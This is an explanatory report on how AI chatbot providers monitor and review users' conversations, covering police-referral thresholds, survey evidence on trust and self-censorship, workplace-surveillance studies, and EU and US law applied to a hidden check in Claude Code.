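People also read chats for reasons unrelated to misuse. In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) revealed that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. The work is meant to improve ChatGPT, for instance by making it less likely to flatter users. One person who worked with the prompts doubted that users knew about this work.

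The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that a summary of ChatGPT's "memories" of the user also appears above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live. Someone who discusses a rare illness and lives in a small town could be recognisable without a name.

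Meta's contractors had described a similar problem a year earlier. Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* reports that four of them repeatedly saw names, phone numbers and email addresses in chats with Meta's AI. Some users had typed these details themselves, but in other cases Meta had placed them beside the chat. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what contractors see, and that its published policies let them see some personal data for personalisation work.

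Project Lily raises the same question of what counts as disclosure, although it is not usage monitoring. Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that humans may read their chats. The company replied only after publication, pointing to a help page that users could in principle have found. Google puts a line about human review in Gemini itself, where people are more likely to see it. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models, but only for users who have turned on the relevant setting.

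Users can easily confuse safety review of their chats with quality review. Someone who has accepted that a trained reviewer may read a chat about a bomb has not necessarily agreed to let a contractor grade a chat about a divorce. If a company is vague about quality review, users may also become suspicious of safety review, which is easier to justify. A provider could reduce the confusion by stating separately, in the product, who reads chats for safety and who reads them for quality, and which kind of review users can refuse.

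### A lower threshold or more openness

After Tumbler Ridge, the case for reporting more users to the police seems strong. OpenAI's staff had identified the shooter, and some had wanted to call the police. People who plan violence often don't state a date and method, so a rule that requires these details will miss some of them. Supporters can also point to therapists, who must break confidentiality when a client is dangerous.

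But therapists usually know the people they report, while a provider's reviewers have only the text and some account records. Reviewers also screen far more people, nearly all of them harmless. Suppose they examine 10,000 users who talk about violence, of whom ten intend an attack. A strict threshold refers 200 users to the police, including five of the ten. A looser one refers 2,000, including eight. With the looser threshold, the police would find three more people who intend an attack but also investigate 1,797 more who do not, or about 600 for each additional attacker found.

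Although some people would accept that ratio to prevent a school shooting, police visits can themselves be dangerous, especially when armed officers expect a gunman. Each extra referral also leaves the police with less time for the others. If they can properly investigate only 500 of the 2,000, picked at random, they would reach on average two of the eight potential attackers, compared with five under the strict threshold.

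Geist's broader objection to lower thresholds is that requiring companies to watch what people write, and to report more of it, would encourage more corporate surveillance. Regulators have mostly concentrated on what chatbots tell people, so this would be a different kind of rule. It would also be hard to confine to chatbots, because technology companies carry text messages and emails and store people's documents. The same standard could end up covering nearly everything anyone writes.

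He would instead require companies to publish their safety policies, including the standard for escalating a case beyond a ban, and to report each year how many disclosures they make to the authorities. If a published standard seemed too strict, the government could develop a uniform one. In his view, the lesson of Tumbler Ridge is that Canada's AI minister had to meet with executives to learn OpenAI's rules.

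Publishing the standard would have let Canadians challenge it before anyone died, though it would not have led OpenAI to report the shooter in June 2025. Geist also thinks people should judge OpenAI by whether it followed a proper process, which they cannot do without knowing the process. Outsiders cannot tell whether the leaders overruled some reviewers because they applied the rules carefully or because they were reluctant to get involved.

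Publishing a general standard seems to carry little risk of helping dangerous people avoid a referral, though a company might object on those grounds. The looser criteria that OpenAI published in April 2026, for example, give a would-be attacker no safe way to phrase a plan. The classifier's exact thresholds can stay secret, as they do in the cybersecurity rules.

OpenAI has so far published only the total number of referrals, which does little to settle where the threshold for referral should be. It would help more to know how often the police found a real danger in the clearest cases and in the borderline ones. If they found one in one in five of the clearest cases but only one in 500 of the borderline ones, lowering the threshold would achieve little. If the two rates were similar, the threshold would probably be too high. OpenAI would need the police to report back, which they may not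 always be willing or allowed to do.

Companies also have options between a ban and a call to the police. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such conversations. Since July, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. A mistaken alert to a parent is embarrassing but much less dangerous than a mistaken visit from armed police, so OpenAI can reasonably set a lower threshold for alerting parents.

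These alerts depend on knowing who is a teenager. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behaviour and other signals. Adults it mistakes for teenagers can correct the error through an outside verification company, but they have to give up more personal data to do so. In April, OpenAI announced that adults would be able to name a trusted contact for it to notify when they may need support. Someone in distress might welcome this, but someone planning an attack has little reason to name anyone.

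## Surveys and experiments on users' trust and self-censorship

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclose that employees may read some conversations, but many users seem never to have heard of this. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty et al., 2025) surveyed 211 UK adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. The researchers recruited them without mentioning privacy, to avoid attracting people with strong views about it. When shown the scenario "A user's chat history is read by the development company's staff," 91% thought it was possible, but only 40% had heard of it before. For a scenario in which the authorities use someone's chats as evidence in a criminal investigation, the figures were 93% and 46%.

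Awareness looks even lower in the United States. DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) reports that only 25% of respondents knew that courts or police can subpoena AI chats. According to PPC Land (2026), the company questioned 1,944 adults through an online panel between 17 and 27 June. It asked whether they knew six facts about how AI companies store, review and disclose chats, including that employees can review them. Some 43% knew none of them. The sample included people who don't use AI, but about a third of active users also knew none. DuckDuckGo, which ran the survey, sells a rival chat service that it advertises as private.

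Many users suspect that their chats are not private. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users whether they agreed that their chats would stay private. The average answer was 40 on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). But users who suspect that their chats are not private may still not know who might read them or how long the company keeps them.

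Few people look up these details. In the British survey, 24% had read their chatbot's privacy policy or terms of use. Almost everyone thought deleted chats would be permanently gone within a few days, though Google kept those its reviewers had read. More than a third believed opting out of training would also remove what the model had already learned from them. Only 61 of the 211 knew they could opt out, and 15 had done so.

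### Support for safety monitoring

Verasight's *A slim majority say apps should monitor users and report crime* describes a September 2023 survey that asked 2,000 Americans whether services such as websites and apps should "monitor people's online behavior, and report crime to law enforcement". Respondents were almost evenly divided. 51% agreed, but only 16% agreed strongly, while 24% disagreed strongly. Because the question combined monitoring with reporting, respondents could not say that they wanted companies to report a murder plot they came across but not to go looking for one.

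Support was much higher among subscribers to a Canadian news site two months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The Logic (2026) found that 77% of respondents would require chatbot companies to report suspected imminent violence. Nearly all of them had reservations about trusting the companies with their privacy. These subscribers do not represent Canadians in general, and the question covered only imminent violence, which is a much stronger reason to call the police than most crimes.

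The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,454 Canadians, in which 79% were concerned about chatbots violating privacy and 78% about chatbots damaging mental health. If a company read more chats to protect people in distress, it would ease the concern about mental health but add to the concern about privacy.

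People worry less about employees reading their chats than about some other risks. On a five-point scale of concern, 25% of the British participants rated the staff scenario 4 or 5, 29% rated the police scenario that high, and 63% did so for a cyberattack that leaked users' chats and names. People may therefore object less to someone reviewing their chats than to the stored copies that make review possible.

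### Comparing notice with silence

Tran and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to comparing disclosed with covert data collection. Each participant read 30 short descriptions in which their ChatGPT conversations went to an organisation. The researchers randomly varied details including the recipient, the purpose and whether the user knew. Participants rated, again from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that each case was appropriate and that it would concern them.

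The table gives the estimated ratings for one version, in which an American hospital received all of a user's conversations, without names or other identifying details, to improve people's experience with AI.

| What the user was told | Appropriate | Concerning |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for consent in advance | 41.4 | 62.4 |
| Informed of the collection | 41.0 | 62.6 |
| Not informed | 37.2 | 64.8 |

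Participants rated the sharing of chats as almost equally appropriate whether users were informed or asked for consent. Not informing users lowered the rating by about four points, roughly twice the effect of leaving identifying details in the chats. This effect is small relative to the ratings' standard deviation of 31 points. Participants leaned towards calling the sharing inappropriate even when the organisation had asked for consent.

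The purpose of sharing chats had no detectable effect on participants' ratings, even when fighting terrorism was compared with personalising advertising. This seems to conflict with the Canadian subscribers' support for reporting violence. Perhaps people object to a company handing over conversations in bulk for any reason, but would accept a report about one dangerous person. Participants may also have skimmed the descriptions, since they did not clearly distinguish between a hospital and an insurance company. If so, the experiment probably understates how much people mind not being told.

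The participants in the experiment were responding to imaginary cases. They might react much more strongly if they discovered that a real company had been collecting their data in secret.

Being open about monitoring may also earn a provider more trust than saying nothing. *The reputational and ethical consequences of deceptive chatbot use* describes an experiment about organisations that hide from customers that they are talking to a chatbot. Participants trusted these organisations less than ones that were open about it. Compared with organisations about which they had no such information, they considered them less ethical but did not trust them significantly less. A provider that says nothing about its monitoring may therefore start with little more trust than one known to be secretive.

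Notices can make people more careful about what they type, at least by their own account. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) tested a privacy panel inside a chatbot. Seven participants said using it had made them more cautious, and one of them now removed or faked private details before sending a prompt. The panel drew attention to personal data, not safety review. People who have just taken part in a privacy study may also overstate how much they will change.

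Self-censorship is harmless if someone asks for help with a letter and changes the names. But a patient who leaves out an embarrassing symptom may get bad advice.

### Reading and searching after the 2013 revelations

The best-known evidence of online self-censorship comes from June 2013, when the press used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to reveal secret internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined traffic to Wikipedia articles on subjects, such as terrorism, that might worry readers who thought the government was watching. Traffic fell after the revelations, but accounts of the paper differ on how much. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) gives a drop of nearly 30%, and Common Dreams' *Snowden Revelations Led to 'Chilling Effect' on Pursuit of Knowledge* (2016) gives 20%.

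Interest in terrorism also depends on the news, so some of the fall might have been unrelated to surveillance. But Citizen Lab reports that traffic fell more for the topics that people in a separate survey considered especially sensitive. A general loss of interest in terrorism would not easily explain that pattern.

The surveillance began before June 2013, so the fall in traffic measures what happened when covert monitoring became known. It does not show that the secrecy itself caused the fear. If the agency had announced the programme at the start, readers might have started avoiding the same articles sooner.

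Google searches changed too. Catherine Tucker, an economist who studied them with Alex Marthews, concludes in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2021) that mass digital surveillance had a "meaningful chilling effect" on both searching and Wikipedia use. The effect may not last, since Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* describes an earlier dip, apparently in Google searches, that ended after a few months.

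An AI company cannot prosecute anyone, so its users have less to fear than people who thought a government was watching them. But users tell chatbots far more than they type into a search engine, and the company can pass what they say to the police. In Tran and colleagues' study, 47% of participants had asked ChatGPT about health and 27% had used it for mental health support. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, relative, colleague or doctor.

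Self-censorship matters because honest users far outnumber misusers. Suppose a million people a month ask a chatbot about infectious diseases, and 100 of them want to cause harm. If an announcement about monitoring stops a fifth of each group from asking, it deters 20 misusers and about 200,000 other people. Most of the other people could look elsewhere, but some would be nurses or students who needed an answer quickly.

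Covert monitoring avoids this harm as long as it stays secret, which is an argument in its favour. Disclosed monitoring can reduce the harm if the provider explains clearly what it is looking for. The safety researchers who hesitated to use Fable 5 were unsure what its provider was looking for.

### Monitoring at work

Employers have monitored computers for decades, so there is much more research on employees than on chatbot users. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples with 17,512 people. It reported the results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

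Monitored people reported more stress (0.19) and a stronger sense that their privacy was being invaded (0.34) than people who were not monitored. Their general attitudes to work were slightly worse (−0.08), but that difference could be due to chance.

A separate analysis compared more and less transparent monitoring. Transparency meant how much employees knew about the monitoring, including its purpose and what data it collected.

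| Outcome | Studies | Correlation with transparency | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General attitudes | 13 | 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.39 |
| Sense of fairness | 8 | 0.22 | 0.04 to 0.41 |
| Satisfaction | 4 | 0.38 | 0.05 to 0.71 |
| Feeling supported | 5 | 0.37 | 0.07 to 0.66 |
| Feeling that privacy was invaded | 3 | −0.08 | −0.20 to 0.03 |
| Performance | 5 | 0.10 | −0.06 to 0.25 |

A correlation of 0.24 is modest but noticeable. If half of a company's employees had the more transparent system, about 60% of them would have better attitudes than the company's typical employee, compared with 40% of the others. The effect varied widely between studies, and in some workplaces it may be zero.

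Transparency made people feel that their employer treated them fairly, but it did not clearly make the monitoring feel less intrusive. Giving people some control over how and when they were monitored did make it feel less intrusive (−0.15). An AI provider can offer this kind of control over usage statistics, as Anthropic does in Claude Code. It can't let users switch off checks for misuse, because misusers would switch them off.

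Ravid and colleagues did not report trust separately. A later review, *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, found that monitoring reduced trust in most studies, but that trust in an organisation may rise when employees learn about the monitoring and its purpose beforehand.

The workplace studies do not neatly separate secret from open monitoring. Employees can only have opinions about monitoring they know about, so "less transparent" in these studies often means that they knew about the monitoring but had few details. Employees also can't leave as easily as chatbot users can, so they may put up with monitoring that would make a user switch to another company.

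### What secrecy costs

Studies fairly consistently support the claim that secret monitoring reduces trust more than open monitoring does, provided that people find out about it. Chatbot users considered undisclosed data collection less appropriate, and employees had better attitudes when they knew more about the monitoring. Neither effect is large. Both results mostly concern whether people know that monitoring exists and what it is for, so they provide little evidence about the effects of keeping detection rules secret.

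A hidden check for misuse reduces users' trust only if they discover it. Suppose that announcing a check would lose a company 2% of its customers, while hiding it would lose 10% if it were exposed and none otherwise. Hiding the check then loses fewer customers on average if the chance of exposure is below 20% (0.2 × 10% = 2%). A company that hides a check in software on its customers' own computers should expect a much higher chance than that, as the three-month life of the Claude Code marker suggests. Checks on the company's own servers are far harder for outsiders to find, so commercial self-interest may do little to discourage secrecy there, even though outsiders most need the company to be honest about those checks.

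### Attitudes and behaviour

People who say they are worried about privacy often don't change their behavior. Tran and colleagues' participants rated their concern about ChatGPT's privacy at 64 out of 100, but many still discussed their health and finances with it. Tran and colleagues also cite research that found email addresses, health conditions and passport numbers in collections of real chats.

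One explanation is that people think a useful answer is worth the risk. Malki and colleagues also found that some users distrusted the companies but felt unable to protect themselves. If this resignation is common, a provider cannot treat continued use as evidence that its customers accept its monitoring.

Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. DuckDuckGo found that 58% of respondents were uncomfortable with companies training AI on their conversations. In the British survey, 74% were "not at all" or only slightly concerned about a similar scenario. The countries and samples differ, but so does the wording. DuckDuckGo asked about people's own conversations, while the British scenario was about "a user". DuckDuckGo concludes that people dislike these practices once they learn about them, but it had no comparison group of people who had not been told, so it can't show that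 learning about the practices changed anyone's mind.

Stated intentions to leave are even weaker evidence. In *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public*, a survey by the marketing website Exploding Topics, 28% said they intended to use AI less after hearing about the dangers. PPC Land mentions another company's survey across seven countries, in which one in four consumers said they had cancelled a purchase over AI data practices, but those purchases may not have been of AI products.

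TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. OpenAI's announcement in August 2025 that staff review some threatening chats evidently did not stop this growth, though it may have slowed it. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) dates the fieldwork to 17–23 February, before the disputes over Fable 5 and the Claude Code marker in June, so the figure does not measure reactions to them.

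DuckDuckGo's survey began a week after the Fable 5 dispute and ended three days before developers exposed the marker. It found that 14% of respondents mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data, and 39% did not trust them at all. An April survey by another company had found that 18% trusted AI to keep personal data secure, but the surveys' questions differed too much to show whether trust had fallen.

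Anthropic could learn much more from its own records by comparing cancellations before and after 30 June among subscribers who used Claude Code and those who used only the chat app, which did not have the marker. If cancellations rose only among Claude Code users, the marker would be a likely reason, unless a competitor had released a better coding assistant in the same week.

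## What the law requires providers to tell users

In the European Union, a provider must tell users how it monitors them. US federal law has no general duty of this kind. It lets companies inspect traffic on their own services and mainly punishes those that mislead people.

### The European duty to inform

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. It applies to companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever they are based. Article 5 requires these companies to handle data lawfully, fairly and transparently, to collect it for specific purposes, and to take no more than they need. Article 12 requires their explanations of how they use the data to be concise, easy to find and in plain language.

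When a company collects data from the person concerned, Article 13 of the GDPR requires it to tell that person who it is, why it wants the data, on what legal basis, who will receive the data, how long it will keep the data and what rights the person has. The only exception is for information the person already has.

Article 14 applies when the data comes from a source other than the user, for example when one AI company sends another a list of suspicious email addresses. The company receiving the data usually has up to a month to tell the people concerned, and it can stay silent if telling them would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. A provider that wanted to monitor secretly would therefore prefer to be under Article 14. It might argue that users have not "provided" their time zone when their software reports it without telling them.

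The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, rejected a similar argument in December 2025. Stockholm's public transport company had equipped ticket inspectors with body cameras and claimed that it collected the footage indirectly. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-422/24* (2025) holds that data obtained by observing people comes directly from them, even if they do nothing and don't knowingly provide it. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) quotes the court's concern about "hidden surveillance practices". *Cameras just became a transparency problem*, a commentary by the law firm E+H, calls the loss of Article 14's exceptions the judgment's most significant practical effect.

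The court allowed companies to give the information in layers, with the most important points on a warning sign and the rest somewhere easy to find. An AI provider could similarly show a sentence about monitoring and a link to the details when someone installs a program.

Article 14 requires a company to list the kinds of data it holds, but Article 13 does not, presumably because people know what they have handed over. They don't know this when a program collects data by observing them. The general duty of transparency in Article 5 probably fills this gap, but a provider could argue that "we use technical data to prevent fraud" is specific enough to meet that duty.

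Companies also can't avoid the duty to inform users by removing names before they share data. Constantin cites *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling in which the court judged the duty from the point of view of the company that collects the data, so it does not matter whether an outside reviewer could identify the person. EU countries can pass laws that restrict the duty, for example to protect criminal investigations, but a company cannot exempt itself.

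### Fraud prevention as a legal basis

A company also needs a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one, but misusers are unlikely to agree to monitoring. Article 6 of the GDPR also allows processing that is necessary for a company's "legitimate interests", unless the person's own interests or rights outweigh them. The regulation's preamble specifically accepts processing that is strictly necessary to prevent fraud as a legitimate interest.

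This basis suits most usage monitoring. A provider that compares payment cards across accounts to find resellers has a good reason, collects little new data, and would struggle to find them otherwise. The provider would find it harder to justify having employees read random conversations about health to look for fraud.

However, a company that does not disclose its legitimate interest in processing data may lose the right to rely on it. In January 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on a case about a French railway company that made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" when they bought a ticket. The court held that processing does not count as necessary for a legitimate interest if the company did not tell customers about that interest when it collected their data. Failing to disclose the interest behind monitoring can therefore make the monitoring itself unlawful, as well as breach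 the duty to inform.

### Automated decisions and altered answers

Article 22 of the GDPR limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

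Closing an account that a freelance programmer needs for work could well be significant enough, but delaying one answer by a few seconds is not. The article protects only individuals, so a company whose access OpenAI suspends cannot invoke it.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a human reviews it. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if a bank relied heavily on it. By analogy, a ban would probably still count as automated if the reviewer approves nearly every flag after a glance.

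Secretly weakening an answer also raises a question of contract law. Under the EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019, a digital service must match its description and have the quality that consumers can reasonably expect. If a company changes a continuing service beyond what is needed to meet these standards, its contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, and the company must tell consumers clearly. A court could treat a weaker answer to one request either as a change to the service or as a safeguard that was always part of it. The second reading would be more plausible if the provider had described the safeguard where customers would see it.

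### Reading data from a user's device

The ePrivacy Directive, best known for cookie banners, lets a company access information stored on a person's device only if that person has consented after receiving "clear and comprehensive information" (Article 5(3), as quoted by the law firm Hunton). The directive makes exceptions for transmitting a communication and for access that is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested, but it does not mention preventing fraud.

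The rule protects the device as well as personal data, so it also covers information that identifies nobody. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body of EU privacy regulators, has published guidelines on the rule's scope. In the Board's view, a company gains access when it instructs a device to send information back, even if software on the device sends only the result of a calculation. Mondaq (2023) published a legal commentary that calls the Board's reading very wide. The guidelines do not bind courts, and they leave open how far the exceptions go.

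As of December 2026, no recent amendment has changed this rule. The AI part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus took effect in July, but the data part is still a proposal. The European Commission wanted to move much of the device rule into the GDPR. Member state governments rejected this on 21 October, in the position announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

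They would keep the rule in Article 5(3) but add exceptions. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, counts six purposes that would not need consent. One is the technical security of the service or device, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides must then negotiate. After that, member states would have 24 months to change their national laws. Even if the package became law in mid-2027, some countries might not apply the new exceptions until mid-2029.

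It is also unclear whether "security" would include catching resellers. A May draft by the Council of the EU (2026) includes "prevention of fraud" in security. But White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, describes the October exception as covering the security of the user's device, which catching resellers does not improve.

Lobby groups disagree about how broad the exception should be. The software industry group BSA wants no consent requirement for detecting fraud. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) wants the security exception to ban fingerprinting, which means recognising a device by its combination of settings.

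An exception to the consent requirement would not remove the duty to inform users. The May draft would let some businesses skip the Article 13 notice, but not those that process large amounts of personal data, such as big AI providers.

Britain has already changed its own version of the directive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives preventing or detecting fraud in connection with a requested service as an example of strictly necessary access.

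### A time-zone check under EU law

The hidden marker in Claude Code checked the address of the server a request went through. If the server was not Anthropic's own, the marker also checked the computer's time zone. The following is an analysis of how the rules apply to such a check, not a report of any regulator's decision.

Suppose Lena, a programmer in Munich, uses Claude Code through her employer's gateway. She has just returned from a work trip, and her laptop is still on Shanghai time. The program reads the gateway and time zone settings, detects a time zone match, and sends a date with slashes.

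The ePrivacy rule comes first because it covers reading the data. Lena's laptop stores the time zone and the server address, and Anthropic wrote the program that reads them and sends back the result. Under the Board's interpretation, this counts as gaining access to stored information, even though Anthropic receives only a few yes-or-no answers.

Anthropic would also need consent or an exception. Claude Code has to know the server's address to send requests there, and it could use the time zone to get the date right. Both uses are plausibly necessary for the service. But using these settings to look for resellers serves a different purpose, and the program worked just as well after Anthropic removed the check.

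Anthropic's best reply is that a service needs some protection against fraud to keep running. In 2012, the EDPB's predecessor accepted that some security cookies do not need consent, such as those that detect repeated failed logins. But those cookies protect the user's own account, whereas the marker enforced Anthropic's rules on who may buy access. A court would therefore probably require consent, and Lena could not have consented because she did not know about the check.

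The GDPR then applies if the result is personal data. It probably is, because it arrives with a request from an account that Anthropic can link to Lena or her employer. (If Anthropic handles her requests only on her employer's instructions, the employer has most of the duty to inform her. But Anthropic becomes responsible itself when it uses the data for its own purposes.)

Anthropic has a legitimate interest in stopping fraud by resellers who use stolen cards, and a time zone reveals little about Lena. But the keyword search could match innocent names, and Lena had no reason to expect it. Under the French railway judgment, Anthropic's failure to disclose the purpose may be enough to defeat its claim of legitimate interest. The lack of notice probably also breaches Article 13.

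If Anthropic had automatically closed Lena's account because of the marker, Article 22 would also apply.

A sentence in Claude Code's documentation about the check would probably have met the EU's duty to inform, even with the lists kept secret. It would not have counted as consent, because consent requires a free choice and a reseller's customers could refuse. Taken literally, the current consent rule makes checks on the user's device almost useless against people who want to avoid them, whether or not the provider discloses the checks.

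Providers therefore have a legal reason to look for misuse on their own servers, where they receive payment details and the timing of requests without any instruction to read the user's settings. They still have to tell people about this monitoring, but they do not need everyone's permission.

### Secret monitoring at work

The European Court of Human Rights has considered more directly whether someone may monitor people without telling them. This court is separate from the EU's court and applies the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention binds states rather than companies, so the cases concern whether national courts did enough to protect employees' private lives.

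In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had asked an engineer to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers and had banned private use. It recorded the account's messages for more than a week, including some to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him. The engineer knew about the ban, but the Romanian courts had not established that the company told him in advance it might read his messages. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to private life.

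The judgment lists what national courts should examine:

- whether the employer gave clear notice before the monitoring began
- how much it monitored and how intrusive this was
- whether it had good reasons, especially for reading the content of messages
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what happened to the employee as a result
- what safeguards the employee had

The court accepted hidden cameras two years later, in *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019). A supermarket manager had found that monthly stock losses rose from about €7,800 in February 2009 to about €24,600 in June. The manager installed visible cameras at the doors, which staff knew about, and hidden ones at the tills. The recordings showed cashiers and others taking goods without paying, and the supermarket dismissed 14 people.

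The court found no violation, by 14 votes to 3. The manager had a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, and the losses suggested that several people were working together. The hidden cameras ran for ten days and covered only the tills, where customers could already see the staff. Few people watched the recordings, and the supermarket used them only to find the culprits. Telling staff about the cameras would probably have defeated their purpose. The Spanish courts had also reviewed the case, and staff could have complained separately under data protection law.

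The judges stressed that "the slightest suspicion" of theft would not justify secret cameras. Only an important public or private interest can excuse a complete lack of notice.

The marker in Claude Code meets some of these conditions much better than others. Anthropic had strong grounds to suspect large-scale fraud, and checking a time zone is far less intrusive than filming someone at work. But the marker was in use for about three months and applied to anyone who had changed the server address. This was much less targeted than the filming by the supermarket, which placed its cameras only where it knew goods were disappearing.

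Customers also differ from employees. They depend less on the company, but they have not accepted an employer's supervision, and they may tell a chatbot private things they would never tell a cashier.

The Spanish judgment does not give AI companies general permission to hide their monitoring. The events in the case predate the GDPR, and Article 13 has no exception for an employer or provider that suspects wrongdoing. The judgment is more useful as a guide for a national law that would allow covert checks in exceptional cases. Such a law could require a specific suspicion, a short time limit and an independent review. A covert investigation of known extraction accounts would fit those conditions better than a check built into every copy of a program.

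### American wiretap law

The US Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intercept the contents of other people's communications, but several exceptions help AI providers. A company may record a communication if it is a party to it, or if one party consents, unless it does so to commit a crime or another legal wrong. Someone typing to ChatGPT is arguably communicating with OpenAI itself. Providers of communication services may also intercept messages in the normal course of work if this is necessary to run the service or protect their "rights or property".

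More simply, the marker probably falls outside the Act because it reported a user's time zone, not the content of the user's messages.

The Stored Communications Act covers messages after they arrive. A provider may look at what it stores, but the Act restricts sharing the contents with others. Exceptions allow sharing to protect the provider's rights or property, and in emergencies. Van Dort, in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, explains that a provider may tell the authorities if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury "requires disclosure without delay". The Act does not require the provider to do so.

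The rules are looser for account records than for contents. A provider may generally give account records to anyone except the government, so federal law leaves AI companies considerable freedom to share suspicious network addresses with each other.

Congress wrote these rules in 1986 for services such as email, which carry messages between people. It is unsettled whether a chatbot company counts as a provider of such a service. If it does not, it cannot use the exceptions written for providers, but the Stored Communications Act would not restrict it.

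### Chatbot lawsuits in California

California's wiretap law is stricter because it requires consent from everyone in a conversation. People can sue for $5,000 per violation without proving they lost money. If a shop's chatbot talked to 10,000 Californians and each conversation counted as one violation, the claims could total $50 million.

A company can't wiretap its own conversation, so the legal risk is greatest when a business uses someone else's AI. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people had phoned companies such as Verizon, whose call centres used Google's AI. A federal judge let their claims proceed because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls to improve its own products, whether or not it did so. Other judges have treated similar suppliers as tools of the business, like a tape recorder, as long as they don't use the data for themselves.

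Usage monitoring falls between these approaches. When OpenAI or Anthropic stores a shop's customer chats for 30 days to look for misuse, it protects the shop's service but also enforces its own rules. The shop could avoid much of the argument by telling customers, before they type anything, that an AI company will process and check the conversation. Customers who then continue have arguably consented.

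Californians have also sued over software that records the routing of messages, using a law about "pen registers", originally devices that recorded the numbers a telephone dialled. The marker recorded something about the route a request took, so it might lead to a similar claim. But the law lets providers of communication services record this information to protect their property or prevent abuse, which would give Anthropic a plausible defence.

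The California Consumer Privacy Act requires a large company to tell Californians, at or before collection, which categories of personal information it collects and why. It is clearer about categories than Article 13 of the GDPR, which does not expressly require companies to disclose them. If the marker's results count as personal information, Anthropic should have described them in its notice to Californian users.

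### Deception and the Federal Trade Commission

The main federal limit on secrecy is the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits.

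In 2009, the FTC accused a subsidiary of the retailer Sears of deceiving people it had paid $10 to install tracking software on their computers. Sears had told them the program would track their "online browsing", but it also collected information from secure sessions, such as bank statements. Sears disclosed the full extent of the tracking only deep in a long licence agreement. The company settled and agreed to destroy the data.

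The case suggests that burying an important fact in a long document may not be enough. This matters for Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic described its hidden safeguard in a 319-page document, while its launch announcement promised that users would always know when a safeguard acted. A customer could argue that the announcement was misleading. Anthropic could reply that it disclosed the safeguard the same day and corrected the policy within days, before most customers had relied on it.

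The marker is a weaker case for deception because Anthropic made no equally clear promise not to check a user's server or time zone. The FTC would have to show that Anthropic's silence about the check made its other statements misleading, and that customers would have cared.

The FTC is now examining OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency sent both companies demands for documents on 14 October 2026. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

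CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* links the subpoenas to public concern about the risks of advanced models, so their reported focus is not covert monitoring. But they ask for marketing materials, privacy policies and records of safeguards, which together can let the FTC compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The subpoenas gather evidence and do not show that either company broke the law.

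### Duties to report and to look for danger

US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material once they know about it. Van Dort notes that the largest providers face fines of up to $850,000, rising with repeated violations, but that the law does not require them to search for the material. A company could in theory avoid having to report any by not searching. OpenAI and Anthropic do search, so they have to report what they find.

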